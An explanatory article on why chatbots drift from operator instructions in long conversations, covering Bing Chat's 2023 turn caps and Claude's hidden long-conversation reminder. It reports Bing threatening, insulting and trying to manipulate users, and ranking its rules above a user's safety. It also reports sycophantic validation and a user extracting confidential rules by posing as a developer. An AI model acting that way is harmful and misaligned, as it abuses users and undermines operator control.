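# Length caps and reminders in long chatbot conversations

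## Why a chatbot stops following its instructions in a long conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The company that offers a chatbot, its operator, gives the model written instructions about the product's purpose, its tone and the requests it should refuse. Replies usually follow these instructions well early in a conversation, but adherence (how closely they follow the instructions) can fall as the conversation grows. Researchers call this decline drift. It can be as small as a few bullet points in a product that forbids them, or as large as a search assistant starting to argue with its user.

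Two operators have publicly taken measures against the problem. In February 2023, Microsoft capped how many exchanges a Bing Chat user could have in one conversation and in one day. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has inserted a reminder into long conversations, which is extra instruction text that the model reads partway through. Whether either measure makes sense depends on why chatbots drift from their instructions, and there seem to be several reasons.

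### What the model reads before each reply

A language model keeps no running memory of a conversation. Each time a user sends a message, the operator's software assembles one long text and passes it to the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, followed by every earlier message and reply in order, and then the new message. It grows by one reply and one message each time. A user message and the reply to it make one turn, and a session is one continuous conversation whose earlier messages the model can still read. If the model is curt in turn 12, that can make it curt in turn 13 only because the curt reply is part of the text it reads.

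Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. A token is somewhat shorter on average than an English word. Google advertises a window of one million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, to paying Gemini users, but Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints that the chat product falls well short of that. ChatGPT has both a context limit and a maximum conversation length, according to Digital Today. Because the context limit is measured in tokens, a few pasted tables can use up more of it than many short messages.

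Once a session outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or condense older messages, and the model cannot follow instructions it no longer receives. The user may not notice, because the full transcript is still on the screen. Drift is odder, because the model stops following instructions that are still at the top of the text, word for word. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. An ordinary model did so in turn 1, failed in turn 4 and was still failing in turn 10, after thousands of tokens of its own replies.

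### The instructions as a share of the text

A 2,000-token system prompt makes up half of the model's input when the conversation, including the prompt, is 4,000 tokens long, but only 2% when it reaches 100,000 tokens.

The prompt's shrinking share of the text may help explain why the model stops following it. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from them in proportion to those weights, a step called attention. The weights add up to one, so the system prompt shares a fixed total with every added message. If all tokens had equal weight, the prompt's share of that total would fall from a half to 2%, just as its share of the text does.

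But training teaches models to give some text more weight than other text. If a model gave each prompt token 49 times the weight of any other token, the prompt would still have half the total weight at 100,000 tokens. Models also compute many sets of weights across their layers, and later text can carry information forward from the prompt. The prompt's share of the text therefore shows how much other text competes with the instructions, but not how strongly the instructions influence the reply.

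Four things could make a chatbot drift from its instructions even while they are still in its context window. Newer text may influence its replies more than the instructions do. The model may copy the user's tone. It may build on its own earlier replies, including any mistakes in them. It may also lose track of what the user asked.

### The weight of newer text and the pull of earlier replies

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the model's own replies. The experiment used 28 instructions with a clear pass or fail, such as starting each response with "Indeed" or never using the letter y. The first user message contained one of these instructions, and a conversation of 10, 25 or 50 turns followed, ending in a test question. Each instruction had ten test questions, half of which encouraged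 the model to break the instruction, for instance by asking the colour of grass when "green" was a forbidden word.

The turns in between came from existing sets of questions and answers or everyday dialogue, so the model had not written the earlier replies attributed to it. This let the researchers create one version in which every earlier reply obeyed the instruction and another in which every reply broke it. In a third version, they left the replies unchanged. The table shows the percentage of final replies that obeyed the instruction at 10 turns and at 50 for the question-and-answer material.

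| Model | Earlier replies obeyed | Earlier replies unedited | Earlier replies disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 67.9 → 62.9 | 38.6 → 34.6 | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| Gemma2 27B | 77.1 → 63.6 | 70.0 → 56.1 | 54.6 → 42.5 |
| Llama3 8B | 70.7 → 65.4 | 46.8 → 37.9 | 30.4 → 11.8 |
| Llama3 70B | 83.2 → 77.5 | 62.5 → 49.3 | 58.9 → 16.1 |

Compliance fell with length in every case, but the history mattered more. All three versions of the 50-turn conversation averaged between 4,600 and 4,900 tokens, so the instruction made up about the same share of the text in each. But Llama3 70B obeyed it 77.5% of the time when the earlier replies had followed it and 16.1% when they had broken it. The models also picked up rules from the history alone. With the instruction removed, Llama3 70B still kept to the style rules in 58% of final replies after a long history of replies that followed them, compared with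 3% after an unedited history.

This suggests that one lapse can lead to more, since each becomes an example for the next reply. How easily that happens varies by model. In a separate test, Robinette and colleagues inserted a single reply that broke the instructions five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation and let the model write the replies after it. At 50 turns, Gemma2 27B complied 31.8% of the time, about half its rate after a fully compliant history, while Llama3 70B's rate hardly changed.

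Even when the earlier replies were obedient, compliance fell by 5 to 14 points between 10 and 50 turns. This fits the idea that newer text gradually outweighs the instructions, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024 after seeing drift within eight rounds of conversation. Robinette and colleagues found some direct evidence for it when they altered the attention step in the two Gemma models so that the instruction always received 60% of the weight. In the test with one disobedient reply, Gemma2 27B's average compliance rose from 46% to 83%. Gemma 7B's fell from 57% to 41%, largely because it began to avoid answering questions. At still higher weights it produced gibberish, so a model evidently needs to give weight to the conversation as well as the instructions.

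These numbers are not reliable estimates for today's products, because all four models were old by 2026 and the experiment used no system prompts. Models may well treat a system prompt differently from a request in a user's message.

### The user's tone

One plausible cause is that chatbots match the user's tone, which Microsoft partly blamed when Bing Chat misbehaved in 2023. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. According to that research, training rewards socially expected replies, and longer interactions can make a model more agreeable. An instruction does not easily override this tendency. In a trial described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a chatbot for personal reflection validated the user in 51.7% of turns even though its system prompt warned it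 against being overly agreeable.

However, agreeing with a user is not quite the same as adopting their tone, and neither result shows a chatbot picking up a user's anger or slang as a session goes on. There is less evidence for the influence of a user's tone than for the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies.

### Losing track of the question

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a failure that users may also describe as forgetting. They split each of 600 tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts in later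 turns, at most one per turn. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task in each setting, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Every model did worse when the information came one piece at a time, by 39% on average. Models that received all the pieces in one list scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so splitting the text did not cause the drop. The models lost some ability but mostly became less consistent. Aptitude, measured as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated runs, fell by 16%. Unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%, leaving the best and worst runs of the same task about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale.

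Models stop following instructions partly because they answer too soon. On programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model offered its first solution in the opening fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Early attempts rely on guesses about facts the user has not yet given, and later attempts build on them. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the request was split across turns than when it was given all at once. Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. When the user supplied new documents at every turn, a summary written in the eighth turn drew 20% of its citations from that turn's documents and 8% from documents supplied in the second or third.

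Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis. They accept that performance drops but attribute the drop to a misreading of the user's intent rather than to unreliability in the model. A method they based on this explanation reduced the loss across several models. Two features of the original experiment matter more to an operator than this dispute. The experiment measured success at the user's task, not adherence to a system prompt. The problem also appeared in conversations of only two turns, so a length cap would do little to prevent it.

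### What a reset removes and what a repeated instruction can reach

A reset means starting a new session, so that the model no longer sees the earlier messages. This removes the user's tone, the model's own bad examples and the newer text that competed with the instructions. It also removes the confusion over the question, but the user has to state the question again. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything so far and taking the result to a new conversation. Some earlier material may still remain, since chatbots now carry saved memories from one chat into the next. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, blames this for some of their decline. The same problems can also build up again in the new session.

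Repeating the instructions late in the conversation should work best where newer text has outweighed them, because it puts them next to the newest message. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repetition at the end of a prompt often brings adherence back to 90–100%. When the model is copying an earlier tone or a run of bad replies, repetition can only work against those examples, because it doesn't remove them. It helps little when the model has lost track of the user's question, which the operator's instructions don't contain. Even restating the user's own details at every turn helped only somewhat in Laban and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when everything was in a single request.

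### How models stood in late 2026

Newer models retain instructions better, according to their makers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, describes "strong instruction retention across long, complex tasks" on jobs that run for days. It gives no figures, and such jobs differ from a chat in which a person replies at every turn. The guide also reports that, deep in long sessions, the model occasionally announces a step without taking it, writes in hard-to-follow shorthand, or suggests starting a new session. That last habit appears mostly when the surrounding software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, which suggests that a small piece of inserted text can change behaviour in unintended ways.

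Independent measurements from 2026 still find drift:

- *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, found accuracy falling by up to 12% in three of its settings, one of which has a single constraint, given in the first turn. Where users added or replaced constraints at random points, the average fall was 27%.
- In the reflection trial, which involved real people, 82% of replies kept to the system prompt's length limit early in a session and 62% did so past the fifteenth turn. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* compares early replies with late ones, and the people who talk for that long may not be typical.
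- Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD. In the 200 conversations without any correction, the assigned symptoms faded over 14 exchanges and were still fading at the end.

The press describes the same problem from the user's side. In late November 2026, Parvez (2026), in *The Biggest Limitations Of ChatGPT*, listed losing track of instructions in long conversations among the product's main weaknesses. Claessens (2026), in *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui*, described users who ask for short answers or no bullet points and find that ChatGPT stops following the request while it is still visible in the chat. These accounts can't distinguish drift from instructions dropping out of the context window, but they strongly suggest that ordinary users still run into the problem.

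### What an operator can do

An operator can cap the length of a session, forcing a reset after a set number of turns. A cap is easy to build and limits everything that accumulates as a conversation gets longer, but it also ends conversations in which nothing was wrong.

Repeating the instructions allows the conversation to continue. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder appears at the end of a user's message, so the model reads it just before replying. A reminder is meant to keep the model following its instructions or, if it has already begun to slip, to get it to follow them again. In the second case, the reminder also has to counteract any bad replies already in the conversation.

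The operator can instead show the user a break notice that suggests a pause or states that the chatbot is an AI. If only the user sees the notice, the model's input doesn't change, so the notice affects drift only if the user stops or starts a new conversation.

The software can instead replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. This shortens the text, and a good summary can remove bad examples while preserving the main points of the discussion. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants still correctly use evidence from earlier in a conversation, found that GPT-5 got 76 of 100 items right at every stage, including after compaction. Two small open models that had deteriorated in the long conversation partly recovered after a summary replaced it, but a larger model from the same family kept getting worse.

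## Limiting the number of turns: Bing Chat in 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot added to its Bing search engine, to people who had joined a waiting list. Bing Chat ran web searches and used a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to write answers from the results. Sessions had no length limit. Testers soon published conversations in which Bing insulted them, threatened them or said it loved them, and on 17 February Microsoft limited sessions to five turns.

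Microsoft began raising the limit four days later and raised it to 30 turns in June. It published enough figures for a rough estimate of how many conversations the original cap interrupted. The cap's benefit is much harder to estimate because Microsoft changed other parts of the product at about the same time.

### The conversations of the first ten days

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, had the best-known of these conversations on the night of 14 February. He told The Ringer (2023) that it lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words. Bing's replies included declarations of love for Roose and gave its name as Sydney, its developers' code name for it. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave a detailed list of things to consider,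 then returned to declarations of love. The earlier declarations were still in the text the model read after the topic changed. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) withdrew his earlier verdict that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

Other testers also received hostile replies. When Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press tried the chatbot, its replies called him ugly and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* describes a screen recording posted by Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, in which Bing's messages threatened to blackmail, hack and expose him and then disappeared. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had persuaded Bing to print its rules. When he later asked what Bing knew about him, the reply described him as a potential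 threat and put Bing's rules ahead of not harming him.

Von Hagen leaked Bing's instructions, which can be compared with its behaviour. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the rules, which required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and to avoid being vague, controversial or off-topic. They also forbade Bing to disclose the name Sydney. Bing broke that last rule in its conversation with Roose, and its conversation with O'Brien was hardly positive.

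Willison suspected that the rule about entertaining replies was part of the problem. He also wondered whether Microsoft had relied on written rules, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using human judgements of its replies. If so, Bing's behaviour would have been prone to failure from the first turn, and long sessions would have made it worse.

### Counting the turns in the Avatar conversation

On 12 February a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where *Avatar* was showing, meaning *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out two months earlier. The conversation ended with Bing demanding an apology. Pezzone (2023), in *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird*, wrote that the conversation had gone from inaccurate to bizarre in fewer than five turns. If the whole quarrel was that short, a five-turn cap could not have prevented it.

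The conversation was longer than that. Willison quotes or describes 12 of the user's messages and Bing's replies to them. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes another reply that seems to belong between the third and fourth, which would make 13 turns. The account below counts only Willison's 12.

Bing first took the question to be about the 2009 film. In turn 2 it replied that the new film would not come out until 16 December 2022, and in turn 3 it correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023. In turn 4 it changed the year to 2022, which made its two answers consistent. In turn 5 it asked the user to trust it, and in turn 6 it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Its first openly hostile reply, in turn 8, was "You are wasting my time and yours." In turn 10 it told the user that they had "not been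 a good user", and in turn 12 it offered a choice between apologising, dropping the argument and starting a new conversation "with a better attitude".

So Pezzone's figure is about right for the confusion over the year but not for the insults. A five-turn cap would have ended the session while Bing was still polite. The user would have avoided the abuse but would not have learned where to see the film, and Bing could have started a new session with the same mistake.

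The transcript also hints at why Bing's tone changed. The user contradicted Bing but stayed civil, so imitation of the user's tone cannot explain much of the hostility. Bing did copy some of the user's wording, such as "trust me on this one", which it repeated in its reply. But its own earlier replies seem to have influenced it more. It contrasted a bad user with a "good Bing" in turn 10 and again in each of its next two replies.

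Some of the other strange conversations were even shorter. A second Reddit user asked Bing to recall an earlier session, which it could not do. In the screenshots that Willison reproduced, Bing was pleading for help with its memory by turn 3, said it was sad and scared in turn 4, and asked why it had to be Bing Search in turn 5. These turns would all have fit within the cap.

Bing threatened von Hagen in reply to a single message. This was probably the first turn, because Bing began by introducing itself, which the leaked rules allowed only at the start of a conversation. Before answering, Bing had searched the web for von Hagen's name and found his tweets about its rules, so the material that provoked the threat came from a search, not from a long exchange.

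| What happened | When it appeared | Would a five-turn cap have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to von Hagen | Probably turn 1 | No |
| Distress over lost memory | Turns 3 to 5 | No |
| Wrong date in the Avatar conversation | Turns 2 to 4 | No |
| Insults in the Avatar conversation | About turn 8 | Yes, in that session |
| Declarations of love to Roose | During a two-hour session | Probably |

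People chose to publish these conversations because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often Bing went wrong at each length. They do show that Bing could go wrong without a long session.

### Microsoft's explanation

In Microsoft's first response, on 14 February, a spokesperson told Pringle that the company expected mistakes during the preview and relied on feedback to find them. A day later, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, that it had found that in sessions of "15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or strayed from the intended tone.

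Microsoft's post gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft added that the second problem required a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it. For the first, it was considering a tool that would let users refresh the context or start from scratch. The post did not mention the influence of the model's own earlier replies, which seems to have played a part in the Avatar conversation.

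One journalist's experience fits the diagnosis fairly well. In *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, Comeau (2023) admitted to pestering the chatbot and found that every answer began to take the same format. Later in the session, Bing listed a change to the iPhone 14 among the things it had learned about Comeau, who had never mentioned a phone.

The figure of 15 questions is less convincing. Microsoft published no data to support it, and the Avatar conversation turned hostile at about half that length. Bing also responded defensively after just a handful of questions about its past mistakes, according to an Associated Press report carried by NBC DFW. Trouble may well have been more common after 15 questions, but it sometimes began earlier.

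In March, gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* gave a more technical explanation, that Bing sometimes could not tell its own answers, search results and users' queries apart. The operator's software has to mark where each of these begins and who wrote it. If those marks are unclear, every turn adds more text whose origin the model can mistake. This would explain why longer sessions were worse, and why a problem could arise early when a search brought in provocative material. Better marking could reduce the confusion without limiting the length of conversations.

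Microsoft said its staff would not typically have encountered such long, complex sessions in internal testing. That may be true, but Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed to an earlier public test in India, where users had posted similar complaints by November 2022.

### The cap of 17 February

By 17 February, the press had reported that Microsoft was considering limits on conversation length. That day, the company limited each user to five turns per session and 50 per day. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge*, which has the same main title as the diagnosis from two days earlier.

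After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and answered no further questions until the user cleared the context by clicking a broom icon next to the search box. Microsoft said the context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused".

The reset was more thorough than it would be in many current chatbots, because Bing kept no memories from one session to the next. But Bing could search the web, where screenshots and news stories about its behaviour were accumulating. The hostile exchange with O'Brien began when Bing complained about news coverage of its errors. A user who started a new session and asked about the same subject could bring similar material back into the context.

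The daily limit is harder to explain as a measure against drift, because a reset clears the context and nothing carries over from earlier sessions. Microsoft gave no separate reason for the limit of 50 turns a day, which amounted to ten full sessions.

### How many sessions the cap cut short

In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports that, according to the company, 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft gave Comeau the same figure a few days later and added that fewer than 1% had 55 or more.

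The cap of five turns came to ten messages, so it would have cut short the 10% of sessions with 15 or more messages. It would also have cut short sessions of six or seven turns, which have 12 or 14 messages and so belong to Microsoft's other 90%. The share of sessions affected must therefore have been higher than 10%, but Microsoft did not publish the number of six- and seven-turn sessions.

The cap of five turns was also only a third of the 15 questions that Microsoft had called risky. By Microsoft's figures, between 1% and 10% of sessions reached that length, which is 30 messages counting replies. A cap of 14 turns would have kept every session below it while interrupting at most 10% of them, whereas the five-turn cap interrupted at least 10%.

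These calculations assume that Microsoft counted Bing's replies as messages. If it counted only what users wrote, 10% of sessions had reached 15 questions, and the cap would have interrupted those sessions and every session with 6 to 14 questions. The lower bound of 10% holds in either case.

Most of the interrupted sessions were probably harmless. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among the million testers Bing Chat had by then. If each tester had held just one session, a five-turn cap would have cut short at least 100,000 sessions. Nearly all of those would have been false alarms if Mehdi was right. He had an interest in playing the problem down, and many users must have had odd conversations without publishing them. But even if the true number was a thousand times higher, false alarms would have greatly outnumbered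 the sessions that needed stopping.

The cap was still defensible as an emergency measure. Microsoft could put it in place at once, and if it ended a conversation that was going fine, the user only had to click and retype some text. Some conversations had gone wrong so early that a limit of 14 turns would have allowed another quarrel like the one about *Avatar*.

### What users lost

Testers objected at once. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, dated 21 February, reported that many wanted longer chats back, both to search more effectively and to get more out of talking to Bing. Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media.

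One complaint was that Bing had lost its personality. Popular Science found many users arguing that its eccentricities had made it interesting and versatile. Microsoft had also noticed people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. A cap restricts this use more than it restricts search, because someone looking up a fact may be finished in two turns, while someone who wants company has no natural place to stop.

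Others needed continuity for practical reasons. In a long task, each answer builds on details the user has already given, and a reset after five turns meant they had to give them again. Users might also need some of those turns to correct Bing's misunderstandings. In the Avatar conversation, the user used one of the first five to explain which film they meant.

The daily limit added to the annoyance, since ordinary searches counted towards it until 24 February. Even after Microsoft had raised the limit several times, one reader commented under the gHacks article that a single chat had triggered a message saying the day's allowance was used up.

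Apart from its effect on drift, the cap may have made it harder to get around Bing's safeguards. Popular Science pointed out that users had been doing this with carefully arranged series of prompts, which are much more difficult to fit into five turns. The cap would not have stopped von Hagen, who obtained the confidential rules with one message in which he posed as an OpenAI developer.

### How Microsoft raised the limit

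Microsoft had promised from the start to explore higher limits. Its first increase, on 21 February, added one turn per session. In early March, Microsoft introduced a turn counter with traffic-light colours below each reply, because users found it hard to tell when they would have to start again. The counter let them save their last turn for something useful.

The same update gave users a choice of three tones. "Precise" produced shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" produced longer, more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell in between. The choice followed from Microsoft's diagnosis of 15 February, when the company had promised more control over the chatbot's style.

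The limit then rose quickly. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported an increase to eight, and on 8 March Mehdi announced ten turns in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). Mehdi attributed the increase to "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no measurements. A week later the limit was 15 (Endicott, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, 2023), a session length that Microsoft had called risky a month before.

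At the end of March, Microsoft tried a limit of 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go", as its vice president Michael Schechter put it (quoted in OnMSFT, 2023). It kept that limit until 1 June, then raised it to 30, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). The last increase also applied to saved conversations, so Microsoft invited users to continue chats that had stopped at the old limit.

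| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other changes at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Bing stops discussing itself |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft announces a test of tone settings |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Searches stop counting towards the limit; new tagging system; new prompt follows within days |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 | Turn counter and tone settings now available |
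| 8 March | 10 | 120 | |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Test of shorter, quicker replies in the Balanced setting |
| 25–26 March | 20 | 200 | |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Users can continue chats that had reached the old limit |

The only reduction in the limit seems to have been accidental. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reported that the session limit had briefly fallen from eight turns to six, which Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, called a regression.

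The increases greatly reduced the number of people affected. If sessions had stayed as long as Microsoft reported in February, a cap of eight turns would have interrupted no more than 10% of them, and a cap of 30 would have interrupted fewer than 1%. People may have talked for longer once Microsoft let them, so the later percentages are rougher estimates than the first.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the cap

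On the day Microsoft introduced the cap, Bing also stopped discussing itself. Popular Science listed three restrictions that testers noticed that Friday: the session limit, the daily limit, and this refusal. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, found that Bing now declined questions it would have answered a week earlier. When asked how it worked or what rules it followed, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation.

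This second restriction could have prevented some of the incidents by itself. Von Hagen had asked Bing about its rules, the distressed Reddit conversation was about its memory, and O'Brien's involved its past mistakes. A chatbot that refuses such questions has little opportunity to produce those replies, however long the session lasts. A question about cinema times would not have triggered a refusal, so it is the cap that would have stopped the Avatar conversation. Either measure might have stopped Roose's conversation, since Bing's identity as Sydney was a large part of it.

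If testers saw fewer disturbing replies after 17 February, the refusals may have contributed as much as the cap. Other features also changed around the same time. Windows Latest (2023) tested Bing on 21 February and found it "very dumbed down", with several functions switched off, including questionnaire creation. Users who complained that Microsoft had spoiled Bing were therefore reacting to more than the length of their sessions, so their complaints can't be used to judge how much the cap alone made Bing worse.

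The relaxation of the turn limit has the same problem, since it depended on other changes to Bing Chat. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports that Parakhin announced a tagging system on 24 February and told users to expect significant improvements in Bing's conversations. According to gHacks, this system helped the model keep track of who had said what. Parakhin described it as a prerequisite for version 96 of the prompt, which would change Bing's tone and relax some constraints. That prompt was a prerequisite for raising the number of turns, and it began to reach users on 28 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*.

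In its early March notes, Microsoft also reported changing behaviour that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial" or had constrained them unnecessarily. So Microsoft had changed how it labelled the conversation, what instructions it gave the model and how freely the model could respond before it raised the session limit from six turns to eight.

This order of events suggests that the cap was a stopgap. From late March, users could again hold sessions of more than 15 turns, and Microsoft went on to raise the limit. If only the five-turn cap had been preventing Bing's old behaviour, that behaviour should have returned by then, and Microsoft would have had good reason to lower the limit again. It is more likely that the tagging, the new prompt and the refusals had dealt with much of the problem. But the testers had changed as well. Many of the people who talked to Bing in February were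 trying to provoke it, and fewer may have bothered once the novelty wore off.

A proper test would have given some users a five-turn cap and others a longer one, with the same model, prompt and refusals for everyone. It would then have compared how often replies broke Bing's rules at each turn. Microsoft could have done this during its weekend trial of 20 turns, but it published no results. Without such a comparison, operators can't learn from the Bing episode how much drift a cap prevents.

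### What became of the limit

By September 2023, the session limit had largely lost its original purpose. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reported that some users wanted 40 or 50 turns for work on research papers. Parakhin replied that nobody reached 30 and that he never came close when researching papers himself. He said the limit had become "more of a bot throttling mechanism" (a way to slow down automated programs that send many queries) and a reminder to start a new conversation when the topic changed.

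Parakhin can't have meant "nobody" literally, since he was answering people who wanted more turns. But the claim fits the February figures, in which fewer than 1% of sessions had 55 or more messages, or about 27 turns. He also said that Bing could detect a change of topic automatically, a less crude method than a fixed number of turns, but that this would require an additional call to a model and slow the service down.

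Microsoft later renamed the product Copilot and removed the limits in stages. In January 2024 Schechter confirmed that the free version no longer had its daily limit of 300, though the company still watched for scraping and other inauthentic use (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*, 2024). In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it was removing both the daily limit and the limit on turns per conversation for business customers with a licence for Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant in its office software.

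Business users nevertheless kept running into a limit. In a May 2024 post on a Microsoft forum titled *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, Zhamatix (2024) complained about that message. Another member thought Microsoft was only starting to remove the 30-turn limit, which would explain why users still ran into it. People were still discussing the message in early 2026.

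According to a later reply in that thread, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, Microsoft publishes no maximum length for these conversations and administrators cannot change it. Users tend to reach the limit after roughly 80 to 120 messages, or when the context reaches about 25,000 to 40,000 tokens. These are unofficial observations, but 80 to 120 messages would be 40 to 60 turns, at least eight times what Bing allowed on 17 February 2023. The observations also suggest that the amount of text may now matter more than the number of turns, which would better suit a limit meant to protect performance.

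The reply recommends asking Copilot for a summary and taking it to a new chat. A user who answered in February 2026 liked the idea but pointed out that the limit comes without notice, and by then it is too late to ask for a summary. She wanted a warning three to five turns before the end, which Bing Chat's turn counter had provided in March 2023.

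## Repeating the instructions: Claude's long-conversation reminder

Microsoft's cap ended long conversations. Anthropic lets them continue, but in some of them it adds its long-conversation reminder to the user's message. The user normally doesn't see the reminder.

Anthropic has described the reminder in its published system prompts since autumn 2025 but has not published the text. Users have extracted it from Claude and posted it. The extracted text is about 530 words long, and every sentence also appears in a system prompt that Anthropic published in August 2025. The system prompts for later models leave out more than half of this text. If those models received the same reminder, it added instructions as well as repeating ones already in their prompts.

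### How the text reaches the model

Anthropic's published descriptions suggest the following sequence:

1. The user sends a message, and Anthropic's software checks whether some condition holds.
2. If it does, the software adds the reminder to the end of the user's message, between two tags. A tag is a short label in angle brackets, and a pair of tags shows where a piece of text begins and ends. These two carry the name long_conversation_reminder.
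3. The model receives the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message with the reminder attached.
4. The model writes its reply, following the reminder if it is relevant.

The reminder therefore comes after everything else, including the user's question, which should help if the model has been giving newer text more weight than the system prompt. But it would make up less than 1% of a 100,000-token conversation, so any benefit has to come mainly from its position.

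Within a single message, however, the reminder can be much longer than the user's text. If the user types ten words, the reminder makes up about 98% of the message Claude reads. Claude may then comment on the reminder when the user only wanted an answer. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* quotes a user whose long chats kept turning into discussions of the reminders.

Unlike a reset, a reminder removes nothing from the conversation. Suppose Claude has praised every chapter of a user's novel for 40 turns. A reset would remove that praise from its context, but it would also remove the novel's plot. A reminder would keep both and add an instruction to be honest. Claude might then keep praising the novel because of the earlier examples, or it might suddenly turn critical.

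In the second case, the user would have no obvious explanation, because the reminder does not appear on the screen. Some users found out about it from Claude's visible "thinking", the reasoning the model can write before replying.

### When the reminder first appeared

The reminder was probably in use by the end of September 2025, and perhaps some weeks earlier. The earliest known description is in the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier includes the date 29 September 2025. The prompt is on Anthropic's *System prompts* page, which then held the prompts for several models. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same description. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) dates the Haiku prompt to 15 October.

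The prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, does not mention the reminder. Anthropic's Spanish-language page *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reproduces the prompt in English. Anthropic could still have inserted a reminder in August without explaining it to the model. The Opus 4.1 prompt still lacked an explanation in the autumn, when the Sonnet and Haiku prompts on the same page had one.

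Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a user's 2026 blog post in the voice of an AI companion, dates the reminder to "last summer". This is weak evidence for the timing, but it fits the wording of the extracted text, which closely matches the August prompt.

The dates on Anthropic's pages also need care, because Anthropic evidently changed the Opus 4.1 prompt, or its published copy, without changing the date. The prompt now online under 5 August 2025 contains a long section on political even-handedness that is missing from the copy on the older page, which Anthropic last updated after Haiku 4.5 came out in October. Both copies contain the passages that match the reminder, so the comparison below does not depend on which one is original.

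### What triggers it, and what Anthropic has not published

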